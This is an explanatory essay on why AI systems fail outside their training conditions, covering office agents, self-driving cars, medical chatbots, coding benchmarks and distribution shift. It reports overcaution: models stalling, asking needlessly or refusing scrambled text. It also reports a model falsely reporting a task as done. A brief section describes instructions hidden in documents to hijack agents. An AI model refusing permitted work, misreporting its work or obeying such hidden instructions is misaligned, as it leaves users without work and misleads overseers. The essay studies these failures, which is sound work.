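Office work combines several of these problems. *AutoBuddy* (Chen, Madrigal Diaz and colleagues, 2026), a paper from a team at Microsoft, describes a simulated company with six months of emails, chats, meetings, documents and business records. An agent gets access to one employee's workspace as it stood on a particular day. Without being given a task, it has to read the workspace, list what the employee still needs to do, and then do it.

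The researchers ran the same agent with 17 language models, three times each. The simulation contained 120 real tasks for 44 employees, and the researchers knew which messages they came from. A task counted as found only if the agent listed it and cited the right message.

Over the 51 runs, the agents listed 1,663 tasks that the employee did not need to do. On average, each run produced about 33 of these false positives and found about 102 real tasks. Of the false positives, 60% were requests that someone had already answered on an earlier day, 28% were requests to a colleague, and 13% came from background material that contained no request (shares are rounded). The agents rarely made anything up, since 99.6% of the records they cited existed.

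An old request reads exactly the same after someone has dealt with it. The evidence that it is closed is usually in a different message, so the agent has to find both and connect them. Altogether the agents listed 2,304 closed items, correctly marked 1,313 as done, and treated the other 43% as open. The share varied enormously between models:

| Model | Closed items treated as open, as a share of those listed |
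|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 13% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 19% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 49% |
| Grok 4.7 | 88% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 99% |

An agent can also handle a closed item correctly by leaving it off its list, but these percentages exclude such items. DeepSeek-V4-Pro almost never listed an item as done, so its 99% doesn't mean that it reopened nearly everything it read. It still reopened about 43 items per run, while Grok 4.7 reopened 68 and Claude Opus 5.5, which had the best overall score, reopened 12. So the strongest models of late 2026 still make this mistake.

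The test understates the harm the mistake would do in a real office. Chen and colleagues had the agents carry out only the real tasks on their lists, so the false ones only lowered the discovery score. In an office, the agent might send a client the same report twice or restart a colleague's computing job.

Agents sometimes made the opposite mistake with old material. When asked to update a document, GPT-5.4 mini found the reply "Sent this over already" in an older, closed conversation and reported the new job as done without changing anything.

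Ambiguity caused a different failure. In two requests on the same day, a colleague asked one employee to send every unsent invoice of at least 1,500, whatever its due date, and to send every unsent invoice that was overdue. GPT-6 Luna took these for two versions of a single rule, asked which one applied, and sent nothing. The employee could do both, but a cautious person might have asked too. Epoch AI's tests suggested that asking a question can prevent failure on a broad task with unstated requirements, but an agent that asks too often leaves clear work undone. GPT-6.1 Sol found 99% of the real tasks, more than any other model, but stopped to ask or reported that it was blocked on 41% of those it attempted.

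### Questions with a false premise

If a question assumes something untrue, any direct answer is wrong. In the talk published by G-Research, Shane described asking GPT-4 about Snowbonk, a meme that did not exist. She had taken the name from a list of paint colours that a neural network had generated. GPT-4 responded with a description of a tiny walrus that people put in their refrigerators.

False premises are harder to detect when the question looks like an ordinary exercise. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) gave models engineering problems about beams, some loaded past the point of collapse. The models should have rejected those problems as impossible. Claude Opus 5 rejected none of the 20 impossible beams with the original wording, and 5 of 20 after the researchers spelled out the assumptions. A Gemini model rejected 1 with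 the original wording and 3 with the assumptions spelled out. Neither model rejected any of the possible beams.

On a newer set of 20 impossible beams, Opus 5 rejected 14, and it rejected 18 when the researchers also asked for three quantities that did have valid answers. They had expected this to make it less likely to reject a problem. With 20 problems per condition, the smaller differences could be chance, but the gap between the two sets is too large for that. The model could evidently recognise an impossible beam, but whether it did depended heavily on the problem. A single rate of falling for false premises would therefore be a poor predictor of how a model will do on the next question.

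Engineering students would probably miss some of these too, because people who set exercises normally make sure each one has an answer. An engineer checking a real beam can't assume that.

### Reporting what is usual

A clear, accurate photograph can also confuse a system. Bard described the spotless giraffe of 2023 as spotted. In Scientific American's *Please Don’t Ask AI If Something Is Poisonous*, Shane attributes the mistake to how few pictures of such an animal existed online.

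Some invented numbers show how much that can matter. Suppose one giraffe picture in 100,000 shows an animal without spots, and the details that the model detects in this photograph are 1,000 times as likely if the giraffe has none. The odds are still

$$\frac{99{,}999}{1} \times \frac{1}{1{,}000} \approx 100 \text{ to } 1$$

in favour of spots. The model needs much better evidence from the picture to overcome what it has learned about giraffes, and anyone looking at the photograph has that evidence at a glance.

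Shane tried a second program, InstructBLIP, on the same photograph. It never mentioned the giraffe's coat, but it described two chairs, a person in a grey shirt and a small pink umbrella that weren't there. Bard also added sprigs of parsley and a white plate when it described her very simple cartoon of a pie. Both programs added things that such pictures often contain.

Both programs are old, but later models have failed on comparable pictures. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could count features in altered versions of familiar images, such as the legs on an animal given an extra one or the stripes in an Adidas logo given a fourth. Leading models of the time, including OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, averaged 17% correct, although they had no trouble with the originals. Developers have since replaced those models, so the figure may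 be too low for late 2026.

Longer reasoning may not fix this, because a model that starts from the wrong detail can move further from what the picture shows as it reasons. *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?* (2026) added irrelevant cues to pictures and found that models trained to reason generally mentioned those cues more often than the models they were built from. The reasoning models also mentioned the cues more often in their wrong answers.

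### Blur, noise and garbled text

With a degraded input, part of the information is missing. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) built a standard test for this, ImageNet-C, which applies 15 kinds of damage to ordinary photographs, including blur, noise, fog and excessive brightness, each at five levels of severity. Let $E_{s,c}$ be a model's error rate on damage of kind $c$ at severity $s$. Its score compares those errors with the errors of AlexNet, a network from 2012:

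$$\text{mCE} = \frac{100}{15} \sum_{c=1}^{15} \frac{\sum_s E_{s,c}}{\sum_s E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}.$$

AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and lower is better. ResNet-50, a common network from 2015, scored about 77. By 2020 Xie and colleagues had reached 28.3 with *Noisy Student*, trained on a huge number of extra photographs, many of them distorted. AlexNet gets roughly four in five of the damaged pictures wrong, so a score of 28.3 means an error rate of about 22%. Noisy Student's error rate on undamaged pictures was under 12%.

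Artificial blur is also more regular than the flaws in real photographs. Nurses in Thai eye clinics found that a photograph can be dark, tilted and smeared at once, and is sometimes unusable.

Damaged text can also confuse a well-trained system. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) scrambled the layout of competition mathematics problems in 13 ways without changing the mathematics. Accuracy fell by 3% for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but by 53% and 47% for two smaller open models. Claude Opus 4.6 fell by 52%, mostly because it refused to process the scrambled text. A refusal still leaves the user without an answer, but it is much safer than a confident wrong answer.

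### Inputs meant to deceive

The inputs described so far confuse a system by accident, but some people design inputs to make a system fail, by disguising what an image shows or by hiding instructions in a document that an agent will read. Average accuracy is a poor guide to safety against such attacks. A system that fails on one input in 10,000 is excellent if inputs arrive at random, but an attacker who can keep trying needs to find only one input that works and can then reuse it. Agents are especially exposed because they read material from strangers and can act on it. Chen and colleagues told their office agent to treat everything in the workspace as evidence and never as instructions. The rule is sensible, but they didn't test whether the agent would follow it if a message was written to persuade it not to.

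### Are people any better?

People also get distracted, so these failures don't prove that models lack some ability every person has. Hegarty, Mayer and Monk (1995) tracked people's eyes as they read arithmetic word problems. Their evidence suggested that poor problem solvers pick out numbers and keywords and calculate from those, while good ones first work out the situation the problem describes. A model that subtracts Janet's small eggs resembles the poor solvers. Akimitsu tested only models, so we can't tell how many economics students the irrelevant passages would have misled.

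*Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) compared people with a wide range of models on distorted images. The best models did better than people on most of the image sets, although people saw each image only briefly. It is therefore no longer safe to assume that people handle blur and noise better than models do, though in 2023 that was still a safe assumption for a giraffe's missing spots.

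A model's mistakes can be harder to catch than a person's, even when both make equally many. A firm can ask a second clerk to check the first, and the two will often make different mistakes. Asking the same model again is a weaker check. In Akimitsu's tests, the irrelevant passage made models with no reasoning mode slightly more likely to repeat the same answer over five attempts, even as it made them wrong more often.

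## What happens when training is easier than the job?

An assistant that copes with every confusing invoice can still fail at paying a firm's bills, because the job may include things that its training left out. *Simplified training* means training or testing on an easier version of the task than the one met in deployment. Developers usually have good reasons for it, since nobody wants a car to practise on real pedestrians. They tend to leave out:

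- situations, such as a person crossing the road where there is no crossing
- interaction with people, who forget to mention things and ignore good advice
- physical detail, such as friction or a badly lit room
- requirements that the score doesn't count, such as whether anyone else can read the code.

Suppose a share $s$ of real cases resembles the simplified version, and the system succeeds on a share $a$ of those and a share $b$ of the rest. Its success rate in deployment is

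$$sa + (1-s)b,$$

but the developer's test measures only $a$. If $s$ is 95%, $a$ is 99% and $b$ is 20%, the system succeeds on 95% of real cases, so it fails about five times as often as the test suggests. With a missing situation, $s$ is often close to 1 and the trouble is confined to rare cases. When the missing part is the user, it is missing from every case, and $a$ may say very little about the job.

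### A pedestrian outside a crossing

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The US National Transportation Safety Board, or NTSB, reconstructed the crash from the car's own data. The car was travelling at 44 mph (19.8 metres per second) when its radar first detected her, 5.6 seconds before impact and nearly 110 metres away. Uber limited automatic braking to 7 metres per second squared, at which the car needed

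$$\frac{v^2}{2 \times 7} = \frac{19.8^2}{14} \approx 28 \text{ metres}$$

to stop, plus some extra because the software applied the brakes gradually. It had plenty of room.

The software used an object's type and earlier positions to predict where it would go. For example, it expected a vehicle to continue along its lane. But it assigned no goal to a pedestrian who wasn't near a crossing, because Uber's design made no allowance for jaywalkers. It could still have predicted the woman's path from her movement if it had consistently classified her as a pedestrian. According to the NTSB, it never classified her as one. This contradicts Shane's account that the car recognised her with 1.3 seconds left.

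Whenever the software changed its classification of her, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it kept losing the evidence that she was crossing the road.

| Seconds before impact | Classified as | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, alternating | Alternating between the two |
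| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

By the last row the car was about 22 metres away and needed about 27 to stop. The software then delayed braking for one second, a delay Uber had added because it worried the car would react violently to false alarms. After that second the software still didn't brake hard, because Uber had designed it to brake hard only if that could prevent the crash altogether, and the car hit her at 39 mph.

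Uber was relying on the human operator, who had been streaming a television show on her phone. The NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash, and it criticised Uber for poor supervision. Uber had also switched off Volvo's emergency braking. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed perfect sensors, that system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the pedestrian's walk. The missing situation therefore explains why the software needed a backup, but the lack of a working one had other causes.

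Uber knew about jaywalkers and trained its operators to expect them, using motorised dummies on a closed course. Operators told investigators that they met jaywalkers routinely. Uber's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, but more trips would not have supplied the missing goal, because a rule in the design left it out.

After the crash, Uber let the software predict that a pedestrian might cross anywhere, kept the record of past positions when a classification changed, and removed the one-second delay. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software recognised the woman 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact and stopped in time. The simulation is good evidence that Uber repaired this failure, but it doesn't show whether the software would handle the next situation that its engineers hadn't thought of.

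### Waymo's cars and school buses

In autumn 2025, some of Waymo's driverless taxis failed in a situation their software already accounted for. The cars are supposed to wait for a stopped school bus while its red lights flash, but these ones stopped, or nearly stopped, and then drove on too early.

Waymo explained this behaviour in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road-safety regulator. The software also had a feature to keep cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. The feature hadn't caused the behaviour before, but a release dated 20 August changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes calculated that a waiting car was in the bus's way and moved the car on to clear the road.

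Each rule is sensible on its own, but the fault appeared when both applied to the same bus. A test that ended once the car had stopped would have missed it. That may be how the fault got through, but this is only a guess, because the filing doesn't describe Waymo's tests. Waymo's engineers identified the fault in October, and by 17 November the company had updated all 3,067 affected vehicles. It knew of 12 citations and no collisions.

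CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reports at least two dozen violations in Austin, Texas, at least four of them after the update. One on 12 January 2026 had a different cause, according to the NTSB's preliminary findings, which are described in Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026). The car stopped for the bus, and its software prompted a remote helper in Michigan to confirm whether it was a school bus with active signals. The helper answered no, and the car drove past, as did five other vehicles. A change to the software's rules about blocking buses could not have prevented this violation, because the remote helper made the error.

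Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that in November 2026 NHTSA opened a query, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the fix was adequate. The regulator's filing, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), puts most of the known incidents after the update. The rate of incidents could still have fallen, because the update had been in place for nearly a year, while the faulty release had been in wide use for only about two months before it. If 60% of the incidents fell in a period four times as long, the weekly rate would have dropped by more than half. The total is withheld from the public filing, so outsiders can't work out the real rate. Waymo says it has had no citations since March.

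Waymo's cars also had trouble when many traffic lights went dark at once, although they could handle one at a time. The cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but the software sometimes asks a person to confirm that it is safe to go. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark lights in a day, according to Waymo's *autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). So many requests arrived together that answers came late, and the waiting cars added to the congestion.

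A backlog can build suddenly once requests arrive faster than the remote staff can answer them. Suppose the staff can answer 40 requests a minute. If 30 arrive each minute, hardly any cars wait. If 60 arrive, the backlog grows by 20 a minute, so after half an hour 600 cars are waiting and the newest faces a delay of 15 minutes. Fortune (2025) notes that driverless cars generally stop when their software is unsure. That is safe when one car does it, but 600 stopped cars would cause a traffic jam. Testing one car at one unlit traffic light would not reveal this problem, however often Waymo repeated the test. The trade publication IoT Insider reports that Waymo's procedures dated from its early deployment.

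### Chatbots and their patients

Language models do very well on medical exams, which list the relevant symptoms. A member of the public who asks a chatbot for advice has to decide what to mention and what to believe. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) measured how much difference this makes.

The researchers, mostly at the University of Oxford, recruited 1,298 adults in the UK. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student who suddenly gets a terrible headache at the cinema. They agreed on the best course of action for each, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might be causing the symptoms. Each participant played the patient in up to two scenarios, chose a course of action, and named the conditions on which they based that choice.

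The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+, or whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly an internet search or their own knowledge. They collected 600 responses from each group. They also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone: named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
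| Model talking to a user: mentioned one | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Model alone: chose the right course of action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |

In their final answers, participants with a chatbot named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right course of action less than 44.2% of the time. Participants without a chatbot chose the right course of action about as often, and their odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high.

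The table shows that, on average, the models named a relevant condition in 95% of cases when working alone and in 69% of conversations with users. This drop of about 26 percentage points occurred because the conversation lacked information the model needed or the model misread it. Users' answers included a relevant condition at least 34 points less often than the models' suggestions did.

Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information, and the user mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those. Users were also poor at picking out the right suggestion. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Users listed an average of 1.33, and 39% of those were correct, barely better than choosing from the models' suggestions at random.

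The models also made mistakes. Two users sent very similar descriptions of a bleed around the brain. One got the correct advice to seek emergency care, and the other got advice to lie down in a dark room.

Patients often don't know which symptoms matter, which is why doctors interview them, so it's unfair to blame the users for leaving things out. Getting the facts out of a worried person is part of giving medical advice, but exam questions don't test it.

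Simulated patients didn't help predict the result with real people. When Bean and colleagues had another language model play the patient, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 61% of the time, far more often than real people did. The simulated patients' scores were also unrelated to real people's scores across scenarios.

The researchers paid participants £2.25 to imagine they were ill. Someone in real pain might describe their symptoms better, or panic and describe them worse. The data were collected between August and October 2024, so the models are also old. Newer ones would probably score higher on their own, though Bean and colleagues say it is unclear whether users would benefit. More medical knowledge could not have helped much with naming conditions, because the models already scored 95% on their own. A model that asked better questions and explained its answers more clearly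 could have raised users' scores by up to about 60 points.

*MentalHospital* (2026) offers some newer evidence on that skill, although it isn't a repeat of the Oxford study. It tested 12 language models as clinicians in virtual psychiatric consultations. Medical trainees beat the strongest specialised medical model, Baichuan-M2, by an average of 27 percentage points on five objective measures, and experienced clinicians beat it by 37. Raters judged that the best models matched or beat the experts on expressed empathy and on the quality of diagnosis and treatment, but the models lagged behind in conducting the interview. This agrees with the Oxford result, though the results may be weak evidence of how the same models would do with real patients.

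### Dark rooms and dropped cubes

Physical details are easy to leave out of training because they seem unrelated to the hard part of the task. Google's system for detecting diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina had reached specialist-level accuracy in earlier studies. Emma Beede and colleagues (2020) then watched nurses use it in 11 Thai clinics. Many rooms were too bright for good photographs. Google had designed the system to reject unclear images, and it rejected about 21% of the first 1,838.

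Rejecting a doubtful image is a sensible precaution on a test set, where it costs nothing. In the clinics, it could mean telling a patient to travel to a hospital on another day, even when the nurse could see that the eye looked healthy. If the system was right about 90% of the images it accepted, it gave a correct answer for only

$$0.79 \times 0.90 \approx 71\%$$

of all the images. Slow internet connections also delayed the results while patients queued. The study describes one system in its first months, and a clinic could fix much of this with a curtain and a better connection. None of it would have shown up in a test on clear photographs.

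In 2019, OpenAI's robot hand solved a Rubik's cube. Shane pointed out in the talk published by G-Research that the hard part was turning the cube without dropping it. Programs had long been able to work out the moves, which many people took to be the achievement. Someone had to put the cube into the hand first, and the hand still dropped it about eight times out of ten.

OpenAI had trained the hand's control program entirely in simulation. A simulated hand can practise for the equivalent of thousands of years without wearing out, but its fingers and the cube never slide, bend or stick exactly as real ones do. To compensate, OpenAI randomly varied the simulated physics. The real hand solved 20% of the most difficult scrambles and 60% of easier ones that needed about half as many turns. Longer solutions give the hand more chances to drop the cube, which probably explains much of the difference.

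The 20% success rate was still an achievement for a program trained only in simulation. It could sometimes finish a long and fiddly task with a real cube, and it could often keep going when the researchers nudged the cube with a plush giraffe. Robots have improved a good deal since, so the result is a poor guide to what simulation can achieve in 2026.

### Code that passes the tests

A system can also practise in realistic conditions and still learn or demonstrate only part of the job if the score ignores the rest. Programming is a good example because much of it comes with automatic tests, which check that the code works. A *maintainer*, the person who decides what goes into a shared software project, also wants code that other people can read, with its own tests and documentation.

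In August 2025, METR, a research group that measures the abilities of AI agents, compared how often an agent's code passed tests with how often it was ready to use. METR gave 18 real tasks from open-source projects to an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The agent's code passed the maintainers' tests 38% of the time, but none of the work that METR checked by hand was ready to use without changes. METR estimated that a person would need 20 to 30 minutes to repair the code that had passed, about a third of the time an experienced programmer would need for the whole task. The agent's work was therefore useful, but much less so than a 38% success rate implies.

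In March 2026 METR repeated the comparison with newer agents and real maintainers, using tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used collection of bugs from open-source projects. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the solutions that passed the automatic tests, even after METR allowed for the fact that maintainers are inconsistent and sometimes turn down human code their project had accepted. But the agents got no feedback and no second attempt, whereas a human contributor would normally revise the code after a review. The rejected solutions were therefore first drafts, and some might have needed only small changes.

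*What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) makes a similar argument about office work. The study, done for Epoch AI, examines three tests: the Remote Labor Index, OpenAI's GDPval and APEX-Agents, from the data company Mercor. In all three, the system gets one fixed set of instructions and hands in one set of results. It never has to find out what a client really wants, respond to criticism, or fit its work to a company's policies. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index also supply only the files that the task needs. APEX-Agents deliberately includes irrelevant files and half-finished projects, but nobody knows how closely these resemble the mess in a real office.

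Some of the tasks also get easier over time. About 5% of GDPval tasks are set on a date that has now passed. One task is to write a forward-looking analysis of the energy market in the first half of 2025, which a model with web access can now write with hindsight.

As of February 2026, the best scores were 74% on GDPval, 30% on APEX-Agents and 4% on the Remote Labor Index. The Remote Labor Index has inputs as tidy as GDPval's, so tidiness can't explain the order of the scores. Its projects take people about four times as long as GDPval's tasks and mostly require images, video or 3D models, which AI systems handled badly at the time.

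Brand and Burnham conclude that AI able to score highly on such tests would change how people work, but that the scores wouldn't show it could do whole jobs. Workers would spend less time carrying out tasks and more time planning, delegating and checking. Brand and Burnham argue that the tests leave things out, but they don't measure how much the omissions matter. Epoch's later trials of models on its own work provide some of that measurement, and no model completed a task to Epoch's standard.

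### When a simpler version is enough

Training doesn't have to copy the job exactly. In the formula $sa + (1-s)b$, leaving cases out of training does little harm if they are rare and failing on them has minor consequences, or if the skill carries over so that $b$ is close to $a$. Chess programs lose nothing by learning from simulated games, because simulated chess is the same game as real chess.

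A racing drone called Swift shows that skill can also carry over to the physical world. Elia Kaufmann and colleagues (2023) trained it in simulation to fly through a series of gates at high speed, then raced it against three champion human pilots on a real track. Swift won 15 of the 25 races and recorded the fastest time. Before the races, the researchers had briefly flown the real drone to measure how its motion and position estimates differed from the simulated ones, then added those differences to the simulation and continued training there. They didn't need to simulate the crowd, the floor or the weather, because none of these affected how the drone flew indoors.

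Swift's success depended on the researchers knowing which details mattered, and on the track staying the same. Its vision system relied on the gates and lighting looking much as they had when the researchers prepared it. A human pilot whose drone hit a gate could often recover and carry on if the hardware still worked. Swift had not been trained to do this, because a crash ended the race in training.

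## What happens when the training examples come from the wrong places, people or times?

Swift was trained for the same track on which it later raced, but few systems are used in conditions that match their training so closely. A hospital may buy a model trained on data from other hospitals' patients, and a bank may check this year's payments with a model trained on last year's. The training may have covered every part of the job, but with cases unlike the ones the model now handles.

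### Three kinds of shift

Write $p_S$ for the distribution of the training data (the source) and $p_T$ for the distribution in deployment (the target). Any distribution of inputs $x$ and right answers $y$ can be split in two ways:

$$p(x, y) = p(x)\,p(y \mid x) = p(y)\,p(x \mid y).$$

Here $p(x)$ is how common each input is, and $p(y)$ is how common each answer is. The factor $p(y \mid x)$ is how likely each answer is for a given input, and $p(x \mid y)$ is how likely each input is for a given answer.

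| Kind of shift | What changes | What stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | $p_S(x) \neq p_T(x)$ | $p(y \mid x)$ | More clips come from cars, but each clip still has the same right transcript |
| Label shift | $p_S(y) \neq p_T(y)$ | $p(x \mid y)$ | A disease is rarer, but people who have it look the same |
| Concept shift | $p_S(y \mid x) \neq p_T(y \mid x)$ | Possibly $p(x)$ | The same house costs more in New York than in Detroit |

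The names vary between authors. Tian (2024), in *Lecture 2*, for example, calls the last kind posterior drift.

Covariate shift makes a model less accurate when the inputs that become more common are ones it learned badly. A perfect model would be unaffected, because its answers would still be right for every input. Concept shift makes even a perfect model wrong, and training on more data from the old source only makes it more confident in its wrong answers. After label shift, a model can usually still rank cases from least to most likely, but its probabilities are wrong.

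The categories in the table overlap. If a disease becomes rarer, a patient with a given set of symptoms is less likely to have it, so $p(y \mid x)$ changes too. This is still label shift because the symptoms of the sick and of the healthy have stayed the same. In practice, a change of place or time often alters several factors at once.

### When the outcome becomes rarer

Doctors call recall *sensitivity* and precision *positive predictive value*. Suppose a test for a disease has 90% sensitivity and 90% *specificity*, meaning that it clears 90% of the people who don't have the disease. Its positive predictive value depends on the share $\pi$ of people tested who are ill:

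$$\text{PPV} = \frac{0.9\,\pi}{0.9\,\pi + 0.1\,(1 - \pi)}.$$

Developers often build a test on equal numbers of sick and healthy people so that they have enough sick people to learn from. In that sample, $\pi$ is 50% and the predictive value is 90%. If a clinic uses the test on the general public and 1 person in 100 is sick, 1,000 people will include 10 who are sick and 990 who are healthy. The test flags 9 of the sick people and 99 of the healthy ones, so its predictive value is 9 out of 108, or about 8%.

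Nothing is wrong with the 90% measured in development. It answers a question about a population in which half the people are ill.

If the symptoms haven't changed, simple arithmetic corrects the probabilities. In the balanced sample, a positive result gave odds of 9:1 that the person was ill. The odds of illness before testing have dropped from 1:1 to 1:99, so we multiply 9:1 by 1/99 and get 1:11, which is the same 8%. The clinic can do this without retraining anything, but it has to know how common the disease is among its own patients. The correction doesn't make the test better at telling sick people from healthy ones.

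### Places: the Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that can damage the organs, and early treatment can save lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, a large supplier of hospital records software, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted the model, although Epic had built it on data from only three health organisations.

In 2021 researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of the model on 38,455 stays in the university's hospitals, which weren't among those three. The model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 stays in which sepsis occurred (67%), even though it raised alerts in 18% of all stays. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that the model's AUC was 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. When the model raised an alert, the patient had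 a 12% chance of having sepsis.

Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but that the two teams had defined sepsis differently, so the move to a new hospital may not account for all of the drop. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the official ones and left out scores from after a clinician had intervened. The model had learned to predict when clinicians would recognise sepsis, which is of little use once they have recognised it.

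*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) shows how much the timing matters. It evaluates the same model in three ways on 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan, using the patient's highest score up to a chosen moment and the hospital's usual alert threshold.

| Scores counted | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
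| Up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Until the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Until the first sign of treatment as well | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Every row covers the same hospital and the same model. The result in the bottom row is slightly worse than guessing, though some of the fall may come from the model having less data early in a stay. Epic told Becker's Hospital Review, in *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles*, that other organisations had published evidence that the model benefited patients under different workflows. That's possible, since an alert can prompt somebody to act on a suspicion. But given the table, the Epic model is a poor example of a system that failed only because it was used somewhere new.

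Studies that compare hospitals provide better evidence about place. A study of nine hospitals found that the original model did worse where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several conditions at once. The researchers suggested that sepsis may be harder to distinguish from other problems in sicker patients, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

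Epic released a revised sepsis model in 2022, which each hospital system can tune on its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 visits and stays at four American health systems. It did better than the original at every site, with AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92 compared with 0.65 to 0.84. Since all four systems had tuned it, nobody can tell how much of the gain came from local data and how much from a better design. As of August 2025, more than 100 organisations still used the original model.

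Label shift can't explain the differences in AUC between the four sites. The AUC compares a patient who has sepsis with one who doesn't, so it isn't affected by how many of each the hospital has. It is affected by what the patients are like, and the two lowest AUCs came from specialist centres, where patients are sicker and sepsis more often develops late in a stay.

By contrast, the false alarms depend heavily on how common sepsis is. In the table, each site uses the score threshold at which the model catches 60% of the sepsis cases.

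| | Oregon Health & Science University | MetroHealth, Cleveland |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 6.4% | 1.8% |
| Patients without sepsis who trigger an alarm | 12% | 4% |
| Flagged patients who have sepsis | 26% | 20% |

Patients without sepsis are a third as likely to trigger an alarm at MetroHealth as in Oregon, but a smaller share of MetroHealth's alarms are correct because sepsis is rarer there. If sepsis were as common at MetroHealth as in Oregon, about half of its alarms would be correct. The alarm thresholds also varied widely, from a score of 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many more cases or overwhelm its nurses with alerts.

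Even within one organisation, the choice of test patients can make a model look more accurate. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, tested a locally trained copy of the revised model at Mass General Brigham, a group of hospitals in Massachusetts. The AUC was 0.89 across 198,494 visits and stays, but 68% of those were emergency visits by people who then went home, most of whom were presumably easy to tell from septic patients. Among people admitted from the emergency department, the AUC was 0.75, which is the more relevant figure for a hospital that wants to use the model on its wards.

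### People: face recognition and skin tone

British police use software to compare a picture of a suspect, from a security camera for instance, with more than 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database. They run an estimated 25,000 searches a month. In late 2025 the Home Office published tests of the software by the National Physical Laboratory, the country's measurement institute. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK ICO Demands “Urgent Clarity” on Facial Recognition Bias Claims* gives the rates at which searches returned a false match:

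| Group | False positive rate |
|---|---|
| White | 0.04% |
| Asian | 4.0% |
| Black | 5.5% |
| Black men | 0.4% |
| Black women | 9.9% |

The rate for Black people was nearly 140 times that for white people. These figures apply to what the Laboratory called "a limited set of circumstances", and Eastern Eye's *Home Office admits tech bias as facial recognition checks fail minorities* explains that the testers used a lower accuracy setting.

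The 5.5% also depends on the share of women among the Black test subjects. For the rates of 0.4% for men and 9.9% for women to average 5.5%, slightly more than half must have been women. If only a tenth of real searches for Black suspects were for women, the overall rate would be about 1.4%. That is still about 35 times the white rate, and the rate for Black women would still be 9.9%.

Skin tone can't be the whole explanation, because the rate for Black women was about 25 times the rate for Black men. The Laboratory's figures are broken down by ethnic group rather than measured skin tone, and they don't show what data the software was trained on.

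In 2019 NIST, the US standards institute, found that the false positive rates of face-recognition algorithms often differed between groups by factors of 10 to more than 100. The photographs were good-quality ones from official applications, so poor pictures alone can't explain the differences. Rates were generally highest for West African, East African and East Asian people. But several algorithms developed in China reversed the pattern for East Asian faces, as we would expect if their developers had trained them on more such faces. This is indirect evidence about training data, since NIST compared finished products, not training sets. NIST also found large differences between products, and that the most equitable algorithms were among the most accurate.

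The match threshold that police choose matters as well as the training. Face-recognition software scores how similar two pictures are and reports a match if the score passes this threshold. Suppose pictures of two different people score 0.3 on average in a group the model was trained on well and 0.4 in a group it was trained on poorly, and that scores in both groups are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1.

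| Threshold | False matches per 100,000 comparisons, well-known group | Badly known group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 135 | 2,275 |
| 0.7 | 3 | 135 |

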